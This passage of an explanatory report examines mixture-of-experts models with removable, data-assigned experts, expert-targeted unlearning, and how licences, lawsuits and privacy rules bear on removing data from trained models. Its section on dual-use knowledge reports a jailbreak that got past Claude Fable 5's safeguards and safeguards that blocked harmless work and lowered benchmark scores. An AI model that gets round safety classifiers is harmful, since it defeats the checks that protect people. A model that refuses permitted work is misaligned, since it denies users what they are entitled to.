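Developers often compute this penalty on each GPU, over a handful of documents. Suppose a GPU holds one document, which uses its pool of 32 experts evenly and none of the other 96. The penalty is then 128 × 32 × (1/32)² = 4, and training pushes the router to spread the document over all 128 experts. EMO instead counts the router's choices across all GPUs, a technique the Qwen team introduced. If the documents together use every expert equally, each fᵢ is 1/128 and the penalty falls to 1, even though each document uses only its own pool. Training was unstable with the local version and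 much smoother with the global one.

Local balancing may also help explain why ordinary experts don't specialize by topic. In a simplified model, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that the balancing penalty makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, which could easily be the topic when the batch holds only two or three documents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training includes a balancing penalty for each sequence, which pushes in the same direction, though its effect depends on how heavily the developers weighted it.

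### What grouping costs and what it allows

The main EMO model has 14 billion weights and uses 1 billion of them per token. It was trained on a trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more with a decreasing learning rate. The baseline has the same architecture and was trained on the same data. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five question-answering tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
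|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoE | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min say that EMO matches the ordinary model, which is a little generous. EMO scores lower on everything except MMLU, and the same was true of a second pair of models, identical in size but trained on only 130 billion tokens. EMO is therefore probably slightly less accurate. This comparison is cleaner than Branch-Train-MiX's blending test, which broke up trained networks, and it provides no evidence that grouping experts by subject improves accuracy.

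EMO's benefit appears when most of the experts are removed. For each subject in MMLU, such as law or physics, the researchers ran sample questions, ranked the experts by how strongly the router favoured them, and kept only the top ones in each layer. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 point and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3, compared with about 10 and 15 points for the ordinary MoE. A 15-point drop from 42.4 would leave the ordinary MoE barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

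When asked how much longer one boy slept than another, the ordinary model with 8 experts per layer printed the number 2005 repeatedly, while EMO with 8 experts worked out the right answer. One sample question with a few worked examples is enough to find the experts.

A developer may not need to train this way from the start. In another experiment, the researchers took an ordinary MoE that had trained on a trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only in the last 50 billion. These are the MMLU scores:

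| Experts kept, of 128 | EMO | Pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The model used the new rule for less than 5 percent of its training, yet it lost only 3.5 points when run with a quarter of its experts, compared with about 10 for the ordinary MoE. This matters for the largest models because their developers are unlikely to retrain from scratch just to group the experts.

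### Keeping a subject's experts and deleting them

All of these tests keep the experts that a task needs. They show that 32 experts are enough for medical questions, but the other 96 might answer them nearly as well. To find out, someone would have to delete the medical experts, test the remaining model on medicine, and ideally compare it with one trained without medical text. Wang, Bhagia and Min mention switching off groups of experts only as a future direction, for example to keep gambling and adult content out of an app for children. Ai2 has released the model and its baseline, so other researchers could run the deletion test without training anything.

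Removing the medical experts would probably leave much of the model's medical knowledge in place. With pool sizes drawn evenly from 8 to 127, the average pool holds more than half of the experts, and about four documents in five get a pool larger than 32. Medical text could therefore have trained many experts outside the medical group. The attention layers, the embeddings and one always-active expert per layer also learn from all the data. A developer could leave out the always-active expert with little loss in performance. In the short trials with a fixed pool, models without it scored slightly higher on MMLU with 64 experts or fewer, and 1.7 points lower with all of them.

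Some evidence does suggest real separation. Across 20 million web documents sorted into 24 subjects, the experts EMO used differed much more between subjects than the ordinary model's did, especially in later layers. EMO's small subsets also did comparatively badly on MMLU's miscellaneous category, where models of the same size trained from scratch beat them. This would be expected if each group of experts held only part of the model's knowledge.

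None of this lets a developer promise the owner of a source that its data can be removed. A newspaper's health reporting trains much the same experts as every other health text, and its election coverage trains different ones. Deleting the health experts would remove what the model learned from thousands of other publishers and leave what it learned from the newspaper's election coverage. The pool of experts for a given article can also change during training, as the router learns and the pool size varies. NULLs fixes each article's neurons by its title, so an operator can always find them, but EMO has nothing comparable. Even if a developer logged every expert that an owner's articles had updated, a general newspaper would probably have updated nearly all of them.

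### Unlearning through the experts of an ordinary MoE

For ordinary MoEs, researchers have tried post-hoc unlearning aimed at particular experts. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, compared several versions, including their own, TRACE. The basic method, GradDiff, trains a model to do worse on the unwanted text and better on text it should keep. In an MoE, the text to keep may not reach the experts that need protecting. An expert's total gradient is

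−p_forget · g_forget + λ · p_keep · g_keep

where each p is the share of that text's tokens that reach the expert, each g is the average gradient from those tokens, and λ sets how much the text to keep counts. If an expert processes 20 percent of the unwanted tokens and 1 percent of the others, the pressure to forget gets twenty times the weight when λ is 1. Raising λ for the whole model over-protects the experts that ordinary text already reaches.

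TRACE selects the experts that process unusually large amounts of the unwanted text and freezes everything else. It then gives extra weight to tokens of ordinary text that reach the selected experts. The table shows results for Qwen1.5-MoE, a model with 2.7 billion active weights. The first column of scores is the average across tests of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25.

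| Method | Weights that change | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 53.9 | 59.5 |
| NPO | All | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| GradDiff | All | 25.6 | 23.0 |
| SEUF | One expert and its router | 26.1 | 49.2 |
| ESFT | The top experts in each layer | 28.3 | 53.2 |
| GradDiff on TRACE's experts | The chosen experts | 26.6 | 57.3 |
| TRACE | The chosen experts | 27.1 | 58.2 |

Applying GradDiff to all the weights ruined the model, but applying it only to the chosen experts preserved almost all of the model's general ability. Hazardous knowledge must be accessible through a limited set of experts, even though nobody assigned it to them. Changing one expert wasn't enough to remove the knowledge cleanly. Xie and colleagues found that the unwanted text activated several experts, and they suggest that SEUF has to damage its single expert heavily to compensate.

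They also applied TRACE to the Harry Potter books in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The score for reciting the text fell from 15.9 to 0, and the score for knowing the story fell from 45.8 to 10.7. They had no model retrained without the books for comparison. Since the web is full of Harry Potter summaries, a model that had never read the books might well score above 10.7 on the story, in which case TRACE removed too much. The main tests also measure the model straight after unlearning, so they don't show whether further training would restore the deleted knowledge, as it has in other models.

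The router adds a risk that ordinary networks don't have. *GRIP* (2026) describes how unlearning can change the router's weights so that the model selects different experts. A model could then fail a test because its router avoids the experts that still hold the answer in their weights. TRACE prevents this by freezing the router, but it also freezes the attention layers and all the other experts, so whatever they learned from the books remains.

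## What licences, court cases and opt-out rules ask of a trained model

Reddit tells its users that companies licensed to train AI on their posts must respect deletions. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for training the chatbot Claude on Reddit content without a licence. According to The Decoder, Reddit argued in part that without a licence nobody can confirm whether deleted posts are still in Claude. On September 21, 2026, Anthropic reportedly filed a motion for records from OpenAI, which pays Reddit for a licence, on how OpenAI handles deletions and whether it can remove Reddit content from a trained model. If OpenAI can't remove deleted posts from its models either, a licence protects Reddit's users less than the lawsuit suggests.

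A developer asked to delete a post can erase it from stored files, leave it out of future training, stop the chatbot from showing it, or remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Only the last requires removable experts, unlearning or retraining. Most duties now in force concern stored files, future training and outputs, but a court in Munich has treated memorised song lyrics in a model's weights as illegal copies, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies destroy whole models. No publicly known licence includes payment to a developer for removing one source from a finished model.

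### Deleted posts on Reddit

In May 2024, while looking for more AI customers, Reddit published a policy that bars licensees from using posts or comments that users have deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). An automated connection called the Compliance API notifies licensees when a user deletes something. MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot* describes this as a condition of the licence.

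Suppose someone writes about an illness on Reddit in 2023, a licensee trains a model on the post in 2024, and the author deletes it in 2026. The licensee gets a notice, erases its copy, and keeps the post out of the next training run and out of search results, but it still runs the 2024 model. The public wording of Reddit's policy doesn't make clear whether running that model counts as "using" the deleted post. *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, expressed doubt that anyone could separate a deleted post from a model's training data.

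Saltman writes in *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop* that deleting a post does nothing to models that have already trained on it, and that Reddit doesn't claim otherwise. The article promotes software for deleting Reddit posts, so Saltman had an incentive to exaggerate what deletion does, which makes the admission more believable. It is still one vendor's reading of Reddit's terms rather than the text of a contract.

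Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic could produce a clearer answer, but it is at an early stage. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes the claims and told Fortune (2025) it would defend itself vigorously.

Reports differ on what Reddit wants done about Claude. The Decoder wrote that Reddit demands the deletion of every model and dataset containing its content. The Star's *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission* (2025), a Reuters story, mentions only money and an order against using Reddit content commercially. Such an order could still affect the weights, because if a court decided that Claude makes commercial use of Reddit posts, Anthropic would have to withdraw the model or show that it had removed the posts from it.

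Reddit's case against Anthropic rests on five claims under California law, including breach of contract and unfair competition, rather than on copyright. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copying, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that fair use is a defence to copyright claims, so it may not help Anthropic against a breach of contract claim. The judge wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, and her order decided only which court would hear the case.

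A contract can require more than copyright law does when data has to be removed. For example, Reddit's next licence could define "use" to include running a model trained on a deleted post, if a customer agreed to that term.

### What licences cost and when they end

Reddit was among the first large websites to sell text for training. 404 Media reported that before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years. The table compares Reddit's contract with Google to some others whose prices are public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the prices of the News Corp and *New York Times* contracts, and the HarperCollins terms became public when one of the publisher's authors posted the offer he had received.

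| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | Began in 2024 |
| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million in total, partly in credits | Five years |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Several years |
| HarperCollins and a technology company | $5,000 a book, half of it for the author | Three years |

These prices are for access to text for a limited time, but a model trained on the text can outlast the contract. When a licence ends, the buyer loses the right to collect new material. Whether it may keep running the old model depends on the contract, and most of the full contracts are secret. If the contract doesn't address this, the answer depends on whether the weights contain a copy of the text that needs continuing permission, and courts have disagreed about that.

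Reddit may be the first large test. At the end of 2025, it had $143.7 million still to earn from its longer contracts, mainly content licences. By Saltman's figures, licensing brought in about $140 million that year, so the signed contracts had roughly one more year's income left. *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (International Business Times, July 2026) reported that Reddit was reconsidering the deal because Google's AI summaries were reducing its traffic. Despite its headline, the article didn't establish that Reddit had made a final decision. It described a dispute over traffic and future access, and didn't mention Google withdrawing models it had already trained.

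Investors seem to care mainly about new deals. Reddit's shares fell 21 percent after it reported second-quarter results without announcing a new AI deal, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reported that Reddit also planned to test a login-only version of its site, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. The licences and the login wall give Reddit control over text that developers haven't yet collected, but not over models that are already trained, such as Gemini and ChatGPT.

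Saltman divides Reddit's licensing income by its number of posts and comments and gets about three cents each. No licensee would retrain a large model over one post, and even a cheap unlearning procedure would probably cost more than three cents to run and check. Withdrawing all of Reddit is different, because tens of millions of dollars a year are at stake and one label covers all the text.

Some contracts also govern outputs. The HarperCollins offer barred the model from reproducing more than 200 consecutive words or 5 percent of a book's text. A developer can meet a limit like that with an output filter, without changing the weights.

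At least one licence addresses models that already exist. When Warner Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Suno in November 2025, Suno said it would launch models trained on licensed music in 2026 and retire its existing ones. So a rights holder can get trained models withdrawn through negotiation. But Suno agreed to replace its models completely, so it doesn't need a way to remove Warner's recordings from the old weights.

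### Destroying the files in the Anthropic authors' case

The largest copyright settlement with an AI company required the company to destroy files but not to change its models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and Judge William Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval that month.

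The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, within 30 days after final judgment. Anthropic may keep anything other legal duties require it to preserve. The terms don't require it to delete, retrain or alter a model. The authors gave up their claims over past training on the listed books but kept any claims over the models' outputs, and Anthropic got no licence for future training.

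Alsup's ruling of June 2025 explains why the settlement didn't extend beyond the files. He found that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He reached the first conclusion while assuming, for the sake of argument, that the trained models retained compressed copies of the books. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies. The ruling left them with a strong claim only over the downloading and storage, so they had little leverage over the weights.

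Training one removable expert on all the pirated books and then deleting it wouldn't have spared Anthropic the payment, because the company would still have downloaded the books illegally. Developers who want to avoid a case like *Bartz* need to buy or license their books, however the model is structured.

### Munich and London on copies inside the weights

Two European courts considered, within a week of each other, whether a trained model contains copies of its training material. The Munich Regional Court decided on November 11, 2025 that it can. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts.

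OpenAI argued that its models store learned patterns, not particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they prompt a chatbot to write. The judges rejected both arguments. They reasoned that if a simple prompt reliably produces the lyrics, the lyrics must be fixed in the weights, and that copyright law covers a copy in any form, including one spread across many numbers. They treated the memorised lyrics and the chatbot's answers as separate infringements. They also held that the EU's text mining exception covers copies made to analyse text, but not a work that stays in the finished model.

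This ruling comes closer than the others discussed here to requiring removal of content from a language model's weights. An output filter would stop ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics, but the copy the judges found in the model would remain. To address that copy, OpenAI would have to retrain the model, remove the lyrics through unlearning, or stop using the model in ways the order covers. The ruling was open to appeal, so it didn't settle German law.

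In London, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith reached the opposite conclusion on November 4, 2025, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the trained model available there.

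The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that the file must have contained a copy at some point, and that a model which never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures was not an infringing copy. Getty later got permission to appeal on this issue.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Getty argued that making the weights would have been illegal if Stability had done it in Britain, not that the weights contained its photographs. GEMA had evidence that a chatbot recited its members' lyrics. A British court might well find a copy in a language model if it saw the same evidence, and a German court would have less reason to find one in a model that had never reproduced the work. In 2025 a Hungarian court put related questions about Google's chatbot to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answers bind judges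 throughout the EU but not in Britain.

The Munich test concerns particular content, but removable experts separate training data by source. If OpenAI deleted an expert trained on a licensed lyrics database, the rest of the model would probably still contain famous lyrics learned from fan sites and forum posts, so GEMA's complaint would still apply.

A model can learn facts, style and vocabulary from an article without being able to recite any of it, and under the Munich reasoning, the publisher has no claim over that influence. For an archive like FlexOlmo's math set, the owner's case would cover only the few documents that an attacker could extract.

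### Opting out in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for patterns. Under Article 4, rights holders can opt out of mining for commercial purposes by reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner". For material on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the pages on a website that automated programs shouldn't visit. Article 3 gives research organisations and libraries a separate exception, which rights holders can't opt out of.

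An opt-out applies when someone copies the work. If a newspaper adds a reservation in 2026, a developer who copies its articles in 2027 can't rely on the text-mining exception. But Article 4 contains no rule that the reservation makes lawful copying from 2024 illegal, or that a model trained on those copies that year must be changed. The developer's right to reuse the stored copies is less clear. The directive lets the developer keep them only for as long as text mining requires, and using them in a new training run after the owner has objected would risk a dispute.

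Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including detecting and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the accompanying voluntary code of practice commit to following robots.txt, taking steps against infringing outputs and giving rights holders somewhere to send complaints.

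Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, providers of models already on the market needn't retrain them or apply unlearning to make up for past actions if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers of ordinary models will nearly always be able to use this exemption. A developer whose model had one expert per publisher might find it harder to claim that removal was impossible. This gives developers some reason not to build such models, since making removal easier could also expose them to more demands for it.

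Publishers who opted out before the developer copied their work have a stronger position. If no other exception applied, the copying was illegal, and they can sue under national law for an injunction and damages. A court would still have to decide whether the remedy covers the model or only the training files.

### Erasing personal data

Data protection law is the most likely basis for a demand to remove one person's information. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when a company processed it unlawfully or when they successfully object to its use. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. It clearly applies to a developer's stored files, but applies to the model's weights only if they contain personal data.

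Regulators have disagreed about whether language models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they don't store it, so people can make demands about a system's inputs and outputs but not about the model inside it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said regulators must judge each model separately. They can treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is very small, whether by direct extraction or through ordinary prompts.

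The Board also listed what European regulators can do when a developer has illegally trained a model on personal data. Their options include a fine, a temporary restriction and an order to erase part of the dataset. They can also order the developer to erase the model itself, but only if lesser steps won't work and erasure is proportionate.

The practical remedy for an individual request is often a filter, which changes the model's outputs but not its weights. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, recommends retraining where a developer can reasonably do it, possibly at intervals so that one run handles many requests. It accepts filters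 where retraining would be disproportionate.

Removable experts aren't well suited to requests to remove one person's information, which may be spread over a court record, a local newspaper and a dozen forum posts, each belonging to a different source. NULLs can target a single document, but its shared pool of neurons couldn't withstand many permanent deletions.

California's privacy law addresses AI models more explicitly than the GDPR does. Under an amendment that took effect in January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems that are able to output it. But the state's right to deletion is narrower than the GDPR's, because it applies only to information that a business collected from the consumer, and the law excludes much publicly available information. The right would therefore do more for someone whose private chats a company had used for training than for someone whose old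 posts it had scraped from the web.

### Orders to destroy whole models

The clearest orders affecting trained models come from the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, set the pattern for later orders. Everalbum used customers' photographs to develop face recognition without proper consent, and kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. The FTC required it to delete the photographs, the numerical face descriptions derived from them, and any models or algorithms developed with them.

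Other companies have accepted similar terms. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete data it had collected from children without their parents' permission, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms it had built from them. These orders apply to finished weights, but they require the company to destroy the model, and the FTC didn't ask Everalbum to work out how much each photograph had contributed.

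The products were much smaller than a leading language model, and the companies agreed to the terms in settlements, so the cases don't show that a court would impose them on a model worth billions. The cases also concerned privacy and deception, and a publisher can't obtain such an order itself by showing that a developer ignored its robots.txt file.

A publisher can, however, ask a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them, under Section 503 of the US Copyright Act. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work. The case is now part of a larger group before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright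 Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that November that he had since accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

If Stein finds that the training was fair use, the *Times* will have no basis for having a model destroyed just because OpenAI trained it on articles, although claims about outputs could continue. If he finds infringement, destruction is still at his discretion, and he could order payment instead. He would have to order the whole model destroyed or none of it, partly because what it learned from the *Times*'s articles is in the same weights as everything else. If OpenAI had confined the newspaper's archive to a strictly separate module, a judge could order it to destroy only that module, as long as OpenAI hadn't also trained the shared weights on copies of the same articles from somewhere else.

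## Whether commercial motives could bring removable experts to frontier models

No frontier developer has announced a model with data-assigned experts. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Developers have commercial reasons to build such models, but they could meet most of these needs more cheaply in other ways.

### Who uses them now

A developer could be using data-assigned experts without saying so. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Only three releases broke down their training text by subject in enough detail to pass. All three came from fully open projects, and none were among the 27 releases that offered weights without the data and code behind them. The audit did not cover closed models such as Claude. A publisher would therefore usually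 have to take a developer's word that it had used the publisher's archive to train only one module.

Companies that sell AI to banks, hospitals and governments look like more natural users, because their customers want to know where a model's training data came from. Ai2 (2026) describes two such vendors, Domyn in Milan and AISquared in Washington, which both built on Olmo, Ai2's family of ordinary open models, because Ai2 publishes the whole process of making them. Their customers apparently wanted documentation, which doesn't require removable experts. The Danish project behind FlexMoRE comes closest to adoption, but it hasn't yet trained an expert on hospital or government data.

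### What a developer could gain

Suppose a developer licenses a set of medical journals, a news archive and a legal database. The journals are for hospitals only, the news publisher excludes customers in Germany, and the owner of the legal database excludes rival legal publishers. With one ordinary model, the developer would have to turn away some customers or leave out some of the text. With a removable module for each source, one training run would give eight versions, one for each combination of modules, and the developer could charge extra for each module and pay its owner a share. Separate models for each kind of customer would be expensive to run as well as to train because, as Roland and colleagues point out, they use hardware inefficiently when some of them have few users.

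Modules could also attract owners who refuse to hand over their text. Ai2 (2025) names healthcare, government and academia as likely fields, and quotes Sewon Min, who led the technical work on FlexOlmo, saying the combined model would beat anything one owner could train alone. But each FlexOlmo owner trains its expert alongside a copy of the shared model, which Ai2 gives away, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best weights secret. These companies would need a secure computing environment that hid the weights from the owner and the text from the company. Otherwise, the owner would have to trust them with the text.

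Some data owners would rather keep the resulting model as well as their data. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, continues pretraining a strong open-weight model on its own data. The company gets a specialised model without contributing an expert to anyone else's. Lorica lists Reddit among the companies exploring similar approaches, so even a company that sells its text for training may want its own models.

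A module would also help in a dispute. beSpacific's *A New Kind of AI Model Lets Data Owners Take Control* reprints part of a Wired article that imagines a magazine publisher withdrawing its module during a legal fight. The developer could switch the module off the same day and switch it back on if they settled. Removing the data by retraining could not be reversed this way, so a module could make temporary withdrawal useful in bargaining.

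### Dual-use knowledge as a second market

Developers have a safety reason to restrict parts of a model even if no publisher asks them to. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products built on the same model. Fable 5 is for general use, and its safeguards pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic released it first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

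The safeguards make Anthropic's models less useful for some harmless work. At launch they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions, including some harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to cut false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September, again with identical weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) interprets Anthropic's results as showing that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands, because cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to security.

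A successful attack on the safeguards can cost much more. A jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within weeks of their launch. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the models were back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If the security knowledge had been in a removable module, Anthropic might have been able to keep selling a version without it.

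That requires the module to hold the dangerous ability, which is doubtful for hacking. A model that finds flaws in software probably relies mostly on general skill at programming and reasoning, which would stay in the core. GRAM's tests didn't include breaking into anything. If deleting the module removed only specialist knowledge, Anthropic would still need its classifiers and would be paying for them as well as the module. Virology is a better candidate, since it relies more on facts found in specialised literature.

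Modules have a clearer advantage for models that anyone can download, because users can remove a filter that runs outside the weights. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dual-use modules before releasing a model's weights. From a single training run, a company could then give away the restricted version and sell vetted customers access to the full one on its own servers.

### What stands in the way

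A large model learns from millions of websites, and most of their owners have no contract with the developer. Nobody has tested GRAM with more than 20 modules, and DEMix did badly when its sources were very unequal in size. A developer would therefore probably reserve modules for a few big licensors and put everything else in the shared weights. Those licensors are also the easiest to deal with by contract. Instead of building a module for a newspaper group, a developer could pay it somewhat more for the right to keep any model trained during the licence.

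Modules that few customers use still take up memory on the machines that serve them, though this matters much less for small adapters than for full-size experts. Wang and colleagues argue that modularity can save memory, because an operator of a trillion-weight EMO model could load only the experts that an application needs. They also trained 32 of EMO's experts further and put them back among the other 96, as a first test of updating part of a model. Morrison and colleagues say that separate experts spare developers the costly search for the right mixture of data each time they update a model. Savings like these could bring modular models into wide use without any pressure from data owners. But EMO's experts are divided by topic and BAR's by skill, so a publisher still couldn't withdraw its data from either.

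Post-training is harder to work around because it normally changes the shared weights, which would adjust to whatever the modules contribute. A developer could switch off every module for this stage, but then the finished model would not have been trained to use them.

Facts can also leave a module through training data written by models. Suppose a model with a publisher's module switched on writes a million practice questions, and the developer trains the next model on them. Some questions will contain facts that only the publisher had reported, and none will carry the publisher's label, so the next model's shared weights will learn those facts. Deleting the module from both models won't remove the facts from those weights. The removal is still strict by the literal definition, because no remaining weight was trained on the archive itself.

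Developers could avoid this leak by switching the modules off whenever a model writes training text for the shared weights. They could also label the text with every module that was on and exclude it from the shared weights' training data. Either approach would make their best models less useful for generating training data. The same leak occurs in the common practice of training a small, cheap model to imitate a large one.

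The case is weakened further by how quickly developers replace their models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on September 1. If a licence ends in July and the developer is about to train a new model, the developer can leave the licensed text out and retire the old model on schedule. This option is less useful than the release dates suggest, because a minor update may reuse the previous version's pretraining. The text's influence could then remain in several releases before the developer next trains a model from scratch.

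Roland and colleagues acknowledge that putting GRAM into production would take considerable effort and add complexity that frontier developers may want to avoid. Bugs in how training text is routed would also be serious, since a developer might discover only after pretraining that text from a source had updated the wrong weights.

### Cheaper substitutes

| Substitute | What happens to the source | Main weakness |
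|---|---|---|
| Filtering before training | It never enters the model | Every customer loses its benefit |
| Output filter | It stays in the weights | False alarms and jailbreaks |
| Payment and indemnity | It stays in the weights | Doesn't help an owner who refuses money |
| Adapter on a filtered base | Only the adapter learns from it | Several adapters may work badly together |
| Retrieval from a licensed store | It stays in a database | The model doesn't learn from it |

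Filtering and removable experts both require knowing where each text came from. After Anthropic's settlement with authors, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) advised developers to keep detailed records of their data sources and to be ready to destroy infringing datasets promptly. A developer with good records can leave a source out of the next training run at almost no cost. Building removable experts would add to the expense, and would be justified only if the developer couldn't wait for that run or wanted to keep the source for some customers.

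A developer can pay rightsholders instead of removing their work from a model, as Anthropic did to settle the authors' case against it. Another substitute is an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs and damages, which reassures buyers without changing the weights. Microsoft has offered one to business customers of its Copilot products since 2023. A company that doesn't fear being sued over a model's training data has less reason to pay for a version without that data.

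Adapters on a filtered base are a small, familiar kind of removable expert, and their commercial record is mixed. Lorica reports that before moving to continued pretraining, Thomson Reuters tried simple adapters on commercial models, which improved on the intended tasks but got worse at others. Switching the adapter off for unrelated work would prevent some of that harm, but it wouldn't help with tasks that need both the new knowledge and the damaged skills.

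### Retrieval, from SILO to current practice

With retrieval, the licensed text stays in a database that the model consults while answering. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) used retrieval to separate data by legal risk in *SILO Language Models*, two years before Min's work on FlexOlmo. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 228 billion tokens of out-of-copyright or permissively licensed text. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, only in the database.

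In the version that worked best, the database has an entry for every position in the stored text. Each entry pairs a vector, which represents the words so far, with the word that came next. When the model is about to predict a word, the system finds the stored vectors closest to the current one and turns the words that followed them into a second prediction. It then mixes the two:

p = λ · p_store + (1 − λ) · p_model

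Suppose the store's weight λ is 0.3, the model gives the right word a probability of 0.05, and the store gives it 0.60. The mixture then gives it 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215. If a publisher withdraws and the nearest remaining entries give the word only 0.10, the mixture's probability falls to 0.065. Deleting the publisher's entries takes no training, and removal is strict as long as the publisher's text was never in the model's training data.

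SILO's model predicted unfamiliar kinds of text poorly on its own, but adding the database closed 90 percent of the gap between it and a model trained on the Pile, a broad collection made up mostly of riskier text. However, searching a large database for every word is slow, and the model was tiny by current standards. Better prediction of stored text also doesn't show that a model can reason with its contents.

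Most systems now search once or a few times per question and paste the passages they find into the prompt. This works well for news and reference material, because the system can show its sources and count how often it used each owner's text. Those counts are a much better basis for paying owners than FlexOlmo's routing weights.

Retrieval works less well when a model has to master unfamiliar material. C3 AI, a business software company, has a system for defining data types that doesn't appear in public training text. Lorica reports that models with retrieval alone passed 11 percent of the company's internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate of frontier models to about 60 percent, but each response took around two minutes. This is one company's test of its own software, so the results may not apply to a newspaper archive, where readers mostly want facts and quotations.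 For code, mathematics or scientific methods, an owner's text is probably worth more when it is trained into the weights than when it is retrieved.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

As an illustration, suppose separating the data costs 6 percent of a training run, roughly what Selective Gradient Masking needed in extra compute and what GRAM lost on general text in its smallest test. Suppose also that an order to remove data would require one full retrain of an ordinary model, while deleting a module would cost nothing. If p is the chance of such an order during the model's life, the expected saving is p times the cost of a training run, so separation saves money overall only if p is above 6 percent.

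The threshold depends heavily on both assumptions. A removal could cost less than a full training run if the developer could use unlearning or retrain only the later stages, or as much as several runs if the model had to come off the market for months.

| Cost of separation | Removal costs 0.1 runs | 0.5 runs | 1 run | 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 6% | 60% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
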